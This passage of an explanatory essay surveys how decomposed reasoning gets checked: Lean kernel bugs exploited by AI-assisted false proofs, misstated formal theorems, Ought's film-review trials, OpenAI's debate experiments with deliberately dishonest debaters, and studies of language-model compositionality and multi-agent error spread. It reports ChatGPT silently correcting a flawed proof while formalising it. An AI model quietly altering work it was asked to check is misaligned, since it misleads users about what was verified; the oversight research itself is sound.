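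Types don't get rid of false presuppositions, though. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0 so that division always has a value. The question "What is 1/0?" therefore has exactly one correct answer in Lean.

Definitions keep the meaning of words stable. In the iceberg debate, "displacement of the ice" and "displacement of the ice and air" would have had separate definitions, and the kernel would have rejected a step that swapped one for the other. However, Lean lets users change how formulas are displayed, so a dishonest author could make one statement look like another. To guard against this, someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes it.

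Lean also ensures that every branch of a tree ends. A proof must be finite, which rules out Demski's endless argument that 2 + 2 = 5, and a theorem can cite only earlier theorems, which rules out "nine because nine". Someone could try to compress the endless argument into a single recursive proof that 2 + n = n + 3, relying on the same claim for n + 1. But Lean accepts a recursive proof only if it can establish that the recursion stops, and this one never stops because n keeps growing. By contrast, the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² has a tree with infinitely many branches, but two finite proofs cover them all, one for n = 1 and one showing that each case implies the next.

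### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All of this depends on the kernel applying its rules correctly, and in July 2026 it didn't.

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it's odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked "sorry", and Lean accepted it.

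Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel processed one kind of data-type definition, it dropped part of the definition before checking it. A mistake in that part could therefore go undetected and lead to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

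The rules of Lean's logic were sound, but the kernel failed to apply one of them and accepted an invalid step, so line 4 of the induction didn't hold.

Lean's front end, which normally processes what people write, would have caught the mistake, but Kumar's proof bypassed it by sending the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested closing off that route. De Moura disagreed, because an attacker could find other ways around the front end, and the kernel is supposed to be safe even if nothing else is.

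### What independent checkers caught

Users can also run a proof through a second checker that someone else wrote. The main one, nanoda, did not have Lean's bug, but Kumar's proof got past a week-old version of it by using a different bug, which nanoda's developer had only just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of the design. The release notes for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, say that comparator didn't protect against the bug either.

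Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he points out that Isabelle builds its data types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. Lean does more of this work in the kernel. He also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

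That last point was out of date within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda caught every one the model found. But later in August another false proof got past both checkers. The table shows four of the summer's faults, based on the postmortem and the release notes *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* and *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*.

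| Date of fix or release | Fault | Found or exploited by | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on variables in a definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was safe |
| 28 July | Missing check on part of a data type (the Collatz bug) | Ramana Kumar, with AI | Comparator and an outdated nanoda both missed it |
| 21 August | Wrong test for whether an expression is a statement | OpenAI's models | Nanoda missed it too |
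| 21 August | Verdicts that depended on the order of earlier checks | OpenAI's models | Nanoda caught both false proofs |

*Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five soundness bugs, including the first two in the table, and a possible sixth. Only two of the five affected people using comparator.

Two checkers with unrelated bugs will almost never both fail on an honest proof. Multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake for a dishonest proof, though, because whoever writes it can search for one that both checkers accept. AI models have made this search much easier because they are good at finding bugs. However, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

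Some proofs also rely on code outside the kernel. To save time, Lean can run a calculation as a compiled program and accept the answer as an axiom. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, showed that a compiled text function could give a different answer from its logical definition. This mismatch was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had worked correctly, and anyone who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen an extra one. Lean's developers fixed the most serious part in about three hours and the rest within five days.

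### Checkers with proofs of their own

A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. In October 2026, Lean began to include four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

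Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so a bug in that kernel could undermine the proof, but only if the proof depended on the bug. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. The remaining risk is that the compiler turns a correct program into an incorrect one. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler, and then proved that the two versions match.

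These measures have made it very unlikely that an invalid proof will pass every current checker, but they don't affect whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove.

### A correct proof of a different statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

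This mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this by deliberately misstating Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version requires the sum of two primes minus the target to be zero, but uses a kind of subtraction that never goes below zero. For a target of 20, the primes 3 and 3 pass, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof, correctly, because the misstated version is true.

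Mismatches also occur when nobody is trying to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that Lean has checked the main result.

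*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from the same release. The paper being formalized requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version leaves this condition out, as its documentation acknowledges. Removing a condition from a theorem's assumptions makes the theorem stronger, but if the theorem says that some object exists, removing a condition on that object makes the theorem weaker.

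A machine-checked proof may differ from the written proof even when both prove the same theorem. OpenAI's proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with a Lean proof of a statement that other people had already formalised. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the two proofs differ. For example, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean proof needs five. Lean has therefore confirmed the theorem, but not every lemma in the written proof.

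They show how this can hide a mistake. A user asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid Lean proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have been misled. A decomposition tree would be misleading in the same way if a model corrected it without saying so while formalising it.

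### Comparing a formal statement with the original question

The simplest way to compare the two is to have an expert read them, which works well when the statement is short and uses only familiar definitions. In July 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. skybrian-links' *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* excerpts a post in which Buzzard says he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the Lean statement was the right one, used only concepts from mathlib and had a proof that Lean accepted. He didn't have to follow the proof, which was over a thousand lines long.

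Other statements take far longer to read. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that AI wrote and that aren't in mathlib. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. That inference is reasonable for such a precise list, but Karazoupis's example shows why a successful proof can't be taken as evidence for the definitions in general.

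Another method is to test the definitions. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 formal problem statements that Google DeepMind maintains, includes 2,144 simple test statements. If someone disproves a test that should be easy to prove, one of the definitions is probably wrong. AI provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the open problems, and when one succeeds unexpectedly, a person checks whether the statement was too easy. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports 291 corrected misstatements so far. At least 83% of them were translation errors, made even though the original wording was accurate and explicit.

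Sometimes the original question needs correcting. Paul Erdős's problem 978 asks whether certain formulas produce infinitely many numbers of a particular kind. After several attempts to formalise it, people realised it needed extra conditions and rewrote the informal version.

Language models can help with the comparison too. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) prompts a model to go through a problem's conditions one at a time and mark each as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. This is itself a decomposition, and its checks can be wrong. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 formal statements from real projects, along with the definitions needed to interpret them. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly, compared with 56% for always answering "doesn't match". Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, because another model supplied them and a person reviewed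 only the uncertain ones.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that the general problem of resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but people can still translate a particular theorem correctly. A person who has carefully read the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, including the definition of a natural number, can be about as sure of the translation as of anything in mathematics.

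### Questions that nobody can formalise

Outside mathematics, the doubt is usually about the premises. Lean can confirm that Maria's three prices add up to less than £2,000, but it can't look up the fare. She could enter the fare as an axiom, but the kernel would also accept her conclusion if she had typed £9 instead of £900. Running the proof through five more kernels wouldn't catch the mistake, because they would all start from the same false premise.

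Evidence that supports a conclusion without proving it is another difficulty. No rule in the kernel leads from "8 of 12 studies found an effect" to "the drug works". A statistician could add axioms about how reliable the studies are and have Lean check the calculation, but people would still have to judge the axioms. Using Lean this way may be worthwhile if the calculation is complicated, but it adds little if the main disagreement is about how reliable the studies are.

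The methods for comparing statements stop working too. People can test a definition of "prime" because they already agree that 7 is prime and 9 isn't, and the nearly 300,000 theorems in mathlib give them many chances to notice a wrong definition. If Maria and her friend disagree about which prices are fair, they have no such facts for testing a definition of "fair". Even in mathematics, some problems are too vague to translate. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which classifies mistakes in collections of formal problems, has a category for problems that are ambiguous, ill-posed or impossible to formalise.

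Engineers can often formalise a specification, such as what a flight-control program must do in response to each sensor reading, and prove that the program meets it, but they can't prove that the specification is what the aircraft needs. A machine-checked proof that the Boeing 737 MAX's software met its flawed requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

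## Which conditions failed first in experiments

Lean can enforce the conditions of the induction because it checks every step. When people or language models do the checking instead, any of the conditions can fail. Experiments since 2018 give some idea of which ones fail first.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tested local checking directly in 2020. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

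Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Ought tested each claim at three depths:

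| Depth | What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 seem to include two extra trees, which had too few judgements at some steps of the full version.)

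At depth 0 the judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so they were guessing, and whatever they got right at the other depths came from the arguments. But the accuracy figures overstate how well the method worked, because the researchers chose afterwards how to combine the judgements of a step and how high the result had to be for the step to pass. They chose these settings separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With another setting they tried, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought doesn't claim that depth 2 is really better than depth 1.

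The best setting at depth 2 was also very strict. A step passed only if roughly its lowest judgement was above 23%, so one very sceptical judge could get a whole tree rejected. Each tree received about 32 judgements. If each judgement has a 5% chance of badly underrating a sound step, at least one will do so about 80% of the time. This may help explain why the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, and the problem would get worse in a larger tree.

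### Why judges accepted false claims

To study the mistakes, the researchers used a more ordinary setting, in which a step passed if about three-quarters of its judges thought the claim was more likely true than false. Accuracy in this setting was a little under 60%. Judges accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, and most of these mistakes had several causes.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, part of the claim had no support in the argument, and the judges overlooked this. Eight of the nine trees also contained steps too complex for the judges. Three trees relied on ambiguous or figurative quotations, and in three the claim may not have been false. Poorly chosen rebuttals contributed to two of the false acceptances.

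One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that he emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The judges didn't notice that none of these subclaims establishes that he was glad to see the film's politics spread, though together they seem to. The film's artistic treatment of history excited him.

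The second expert couldn't point out this gap in the argument, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and no sentence in the review describes such a gap. An implication statement would have given the second expert something to attack. Ought suggested the similar remedy of letting rebuttals include explanations.

Missing context also caused errors. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotations calling the people in it "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. A reader of the whole review could work this out, but the clues were scattered through about 5,000 characters of text, and a quotation was limited to about 200. The word "kids" changed meaning between the review and the step, as "between 5 and 10" did in the false count of primes.

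### Why judges rejected true claims

The false rejections came more from the claims and the trees. In six of the twelve, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. One reviewer, for example, conveyed approval of a film by recounting the small humiliations its heroine suffers until she snaps. The paragraph is favourable as a whole, but no single sentence shows much about the film's quality, so short quotations couldn't show that it was favourable.

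In five of the twelve rejections, it was unclear whether the main claim was true. Three trees had badly defined claims, three had intermediate claims that were too specific, and three didn't present their evidence clearly enough. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the rejections.

Step validity failed most often, counting only false acceptances as failures. A false rejection leaves a question unanswered but doesn't break the guarantee, as a false acceptance does. The judges meant to catch invalid steps often missed them in trees with only about four steps.

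### The order of problems in OpenAI's debates

Barnes and colleagues describe the problems in their 2019 debates roughly in the order they came up. At first, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts but tended to rush. The researchers then recruited smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

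One reason was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. One debater was asked whether his answer about melting ice would change if the ice's density varied. He pretended not to understand and replied with a question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections he had answered.

Dishonest debaters also did well when they controlled how a problem was split. They would split it misleadingly and then make claims that were individually true. This is the same failure as in the film reviews, where true subclaims were used to support a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In response, the researchers had both debaters present their arguments at the same time, so that the honest one wasn't limited to attacking the other's framework.

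The team also dealt with evasion by focusing each new round on one disputed claim. This exposed the problem of ambiguity, because debaters who had to defend precise claims could choose whichever meaning suited the part under attack. Cross-examination seemed to help. By the end of 2019 the team was working on arguments too big for either debater to understand, which led to the 2020 work on obfuscated arguments.

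Badly posed questions turned up first, while the researchers were choosing what to debate. Several physics questions looked promising until someone tried to construct a dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for a second answer. A question about slinkies failed because, although videos clearly showed what a slinky does, nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why, so there was no argument to split into steps.

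This sequence shows roughly which tricks were easiest under each set of rules. Debaters had no need to change the meaning of a word while they could dodge questions, or to build an obfuscated argument while they could change meanings, so each repair exposed a problem that an easier trick had hidden. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about unstructured debates, where obfuscation was less obviously useful because dishonest debaters had so many other tactics.

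The sequence doesn't show how often each condition fails. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, and they looked for clear failures to fix instead of collecting statistics. They also ruled out some failures in advance. They screened out questions with two defensible answers, which made well-posedness look easier to satisfy than it is, and they limited the number of rounds, which made endless debates impossible. The 2020 update adds looping and mishandled probabilities to the list of problems but doesn't place them in the sequence.

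The team found a workable remedy for evasion, misleading implications and ambiguity, but not for obfuscated arguments.

### Early tests with language models

The problem in the first tests with language models was simpler, as the models made mistakes in individual steps. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The model either answered directly or rewrote the expression one operation at a time, starting from the innermost bracket.

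| Levels of nesting | Accuracy when answering directly | Accuracy when working in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting the problem helped a lot, but accuracy still fell quickly. If each level had succeeded independently 66% of the time, accuracy would have been 44% at two levels and 29% at three. Actual accuracy was lower because longer expressions also made each step harder. At three levels, 46% of the model's responses were malformed, often because of unbalanced brackets. When each problem branched into several others, step-by-step accuracy fell from 22% to 6% and then to 1%.

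The rules of arithmetic determine how to split these expressions, so the decomposition was sound. The failures were in carrying it out.

In work published in 2022 and 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues described a different failure in GPT-3 models, which sometimes answered both parts of a question correctly but the whole question incorrectly. For example, a model might correctly answer when the telephone was invented and when people first flew, but give the wrong answer when asked which came first. They called the share of questions where this happens the compositionality gap.

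Planning agents showed a similar weakness. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI agents, including a 2024 test in which GPT-4 planned multi-day trips. GPT-4 met individual requirements fairly often but produced a plan that met all of them only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and adding formal verifiers raised the best result to about 65%.

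### Every part right and the whole wrong

In the induction's terms, the compositionality gap directly measures invalid steps. If every child answer is correct but the parent answer is wrong, the step between them is invalid.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks than Press and colleagues had used. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reported that models answered both subquestions correctly but the full question incorrectly in up to 18% of cases.

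*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more detailed measurement. GPT-5.4 split each of 354 mathematics problems into milestones, or intermediate results with known answers. Six models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, then tried every milestone on its own. A model counted as able to solve a milestone if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Each model also tried the whole problem eight times without help, eight times with a list of the milestones, and eight times with the list and all the correct milestone answers. In every case, the model had to combine the milestones into the final answer itself.

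On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, it could solve every milestone but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the milestone answers. On another 7% to 12%, it could solve the milestones and needed only the list of milestones to solve the whole problem, and on 2% to 7% it needed the answers as well.

These rates are not typical, because Wang and colleagues selected problems where a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had solved the parts but not the whole problem. GPT-5.5 reviewed the failures and attributed 22% to 29% of them to grading mistakes, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. Removing those left 24% to 37% of the problems in the gap.

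In some of the remaining problems, the fault lay in the decomposition rather than in combining the answers, because GPT-5.4's list left out a step needed to connect the milestones. The researchers also gave another model, Qwen3-8B, 18 problems that they had judged to be genuine failures by the first model, along with every milestone answer. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of them at least once, and five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers.

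On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones on all eight attempts, but it failed the whole problem all eight times even after receiving both answers. With the same information, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem six times out of eight.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) objects to measurements of this kind because a model that answers a subquestion correctly once may not do so reliably. Suppose a problem has four milestones and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. The model has a 98% chance of solving every milestone at least once in eight attempts, but only about a 6% chance of getting all four right in a single solution. Its failures would look like invalid steps even though unreliable leaf answers caused them. *Composition Collapse* therefore first checks that a model gives the same answer to reworded versions of a question.

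The objection weakens Wang and colleagues' result less than it weakens most others, because their models also failed when given the milestone answers. But it does mean the 18% figure for questions in several languages may include some unreliable leaves.

A model can also retrieve the right evidence and misuse it. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that, on scientific questions requiring several facts, the retrieved text contained the correct name or claim in an average of 87.3% of wrong answers. The model picked a different name, answered vaguely or merged several facts into one. This suggests that finding information was not the main difficulty, but it is weaker evidence of invalid steps, because the model may still have answered some subquestions incorrectly.

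### How errors spread between agents

Many AI systems divide work among several agents, so one agent can build on another's mistake. Yu, Lu and colleagues planted errors in such systems to measure the damage (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, November 2026). They arranged three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a vote and a debate, and asked them questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles.

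When the planted error was in material that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points in every workflow when the error was shared.

A single error caused only a small loss, which is consistent with a tree having a correct root despite a wrong leaf. The large loss from a shared error is more worrying for local checking, because if all the agents reason correctly from the same false fact, someone who checks only their reasoning will find nothing wrong, and a vote among them won't help.

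The effect of a shared error also depended on how the agents were arranged. With a shared error, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38% to 8% when the agents were connected in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

Yu and colleagues also tried to identify which agent was at fault. An agent's output can get worse because the agent is faulty or because it received bad input. Their method subtracts the part of the decline that the agent's inputs can explain, then selects the agent with the largest remaining decline. It found the faulty agent 77% of the time, whereas comparing the agents' outputs without this correction found it 43% of the time. The method resembles algorithmic debugging, which attributes a wrong answer to a step only if everything below that step is right. In a separate test, the researchers disabled some of the agents' functions, which reduced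 accuracy to 17%. Restoring the original instructions of one agent, selected by their method, raised accuracy to 31%, close to the healthy system's 32%.

Agents also sometimes fail to finish. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions, mainly because they lost track of their goal and got stuck in repetitive loops. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found a milder version in reasoning models, which added needless steps when nothing in a question indicated where to stop. DeepSeek-R1 did this on 60% of questions that called for implicit reasoning, while the models did it on less than 20% of questions with a clear chain of facts. The models did eventually stop, so they didn't violate the termination condition, but every needless step is another chance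 to make a mistake.

### When the decomposition is at fault

Few of these studies distinguish a bad decomposition from a good one that a model carried out badly. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that tries to do so while it runs. It classifies a failure as local if the agent had correct inputs and made a mistake, upstream if the agent received a mistake from another agent, and structural if the task was split badly. Suppose an agent writes "≤" in a program where the task calls for "<". The failure is local if an earlier agent had pointed out the strict inequality, and upstream if it hadn't. After an upstream failure, the system runs the earlier agent again. After a structural failure, it splits the affected part of the task differently.

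Xu and Tai's main results don't show how often each type occurred. On a reading-comprehension test with GPT-4o-mini, removing planning lowered the score from 82.7 to 79.2, and removing verification instead lowered it to 75.6. They conclude that verification is more critical than decomposition, which is too strong a conclusion from single runs on one test. The model scored 79.2 without planning, so this test doesn't require much decomposition, and the comparison shows little about tasks that are impossible without it.

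Wang and colleagues tested how much a good decomposition can matter. Given the correct list of milestones, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of 38 competition problems that it had failed to solve directly. Given a list from a different problem, or general advice to break the problem down, it solved 5. So in roughly a third of these cases, the model had failed for lack of a suitable decomposition. In a small pilot with ten programming problems, the correct list raised the share of successful attempts from 6.5% to 41%, and adding tested helper functions raised it to 89%.

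Switching between decompositions by two competent writers made less difference. A second model wrote new lists for 53 of the mathematics problems, and on 83% of them gpt-oss-20b either solved the problem with both lists or failed with both. When it was also given the milestone answers, the figure was 87%.

The best available figures on splits that models devise themselves are still from King and colleagues, who found that 1% to 33% of splits on software-engineering tasks were invalid, depending on the model and the judge.

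### What the trials with people can settle

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks nobody should have expected people to be good at splitting up intellectual work. In a 2022 essay that he described as deliberately one-sided, he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly humans do it. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and wrote that the people in real bureaucracies mostly mean well too, but still get poor results because coordination is difficult.

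Wentworth's main experimental evidence was a relay that Ought organised in late 2018. Each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of work. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. A participant told Wentworth that people spent most of their time catching up on the notes, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone.

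Wentworth also gave an everyday example. A business owner who knows what she wants can work with a lawyer who knows contract law, but Wentworth expected a better contract from an owner who is also a lawyer. He argued that using decomposition to make AI safe requires nearly every problem to split well, because a single subproblem that people can't split properly might hide the most important consideration.

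The relay's organisers drew a weaker conclusion because their players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice, and because they hadn't rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. Each player also received all the earlier work, whereas a person in a decomposition tree receives one self-contained question.

Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted the relay's failure, since ten minutes is barely enough time to explain a hard problem. He thought AI systems would differ from the volunteers in important ways. Once someone has worked out an elaborate procedure, all copies of a model can use it, whereas every new person has to learn it. The enormous tree that amplification aims to approximate could also use strategies unavailable to a few dozen volunteers.

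Wentworth accepted the argument about shared procedures but said someone should test it. He was unconvinced by the argument from size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also worried that a huge tree will contain some wrong but very convincing answers, and that these are the ones people are most likely to pass upwards, even if everyone is honest.

In comments on his *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020), Harth asked whether Shah thought amplification might work even if nobody could ever get a group of people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah agreed that it might. He said Ought had chosen tasks where success would help build a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would count against factored cognition.

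Both men expected the relay to fail, so its failure is little evidence for either view over the other. It also didn't test the induction, because a website checked the answers automatically and no wrong answer could pass. The volunteers failed to find a useful way to split the work, which matters for HCH and iterated amplification but less for debate, where the debaters supply the argument.

Shah is right that short trials with people can't settle what a very large tree of AI systems could do. For the same reason, successes in these trials, such as judges doing somewhat better than chance on film reviews, are little evidence that a much larger tree would work. Experiments with AI systems are more relevant, and so far they partly support each side. MAKER's million correct moves show that copies of a model can follow a shared procedure with almost no loss, as Shah expected. But people wrote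 that procedure, and Wentworth doubts that anyone can find one for most hard problems.

### Ranking the conditions

The table ranks the conditions by how early they failed or, where the experiment gives no sequence, by how often.

| Setting | Failed first | Failed later or less often | Can't be ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's film reviews | Valid steps | Well-posed questions and stable meanings | Trees that end, because the depth was fixed |
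| OpenAI's debates | Well-posed questions, while choosing what to debate | Valid steps, then stable meanings, then finding the flaw in a large argument | Trees that end, because the date of the looping problem is unclear |
| GPT-3 on arithmetic | Correct execution of single steps | None measured | The rest, because the task ruled out most other failures |
| Newer models on split questions | Valid steps | Correct leaves | Well-posed questions and stable meanings |
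| Teams of agents | No clear order | No clear order | All of them, because the researchers planted the errors or studied one failure at a time |

Invalid steps come first or second in the three settings where people or fairly capable models had to combine several answers, partly because of the experiments' design. Ought's leaves were real quotations, and Wang and colleagues supplied correct milestone answers, so the leaves had little chance to fail. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the leaves were false and accuracy fell sharply, which didn't require a new reasoning mistake.

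The evidence about stable meanings is more limited than its place in the table suggests. It consists mainly of three film-review trees and an account of debates that gives no failure rates. But in machine-checked proofs, the formal statement fails to match the original question much more often than an invalid step gets past the kernel.

There is even less evidence about decomposition trees that never end. Ought and OpenAI limited the depth in advance, and the agents that got stuck in loops may not have been splitting questions.

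Ranking the conditions properly would require many trees in which any of the conditions could fail, and a record of which one failed whenever the root answer was wrong. Ought's list of causes, which covers 21 mistakes, is the closest these experiments come to such a record.
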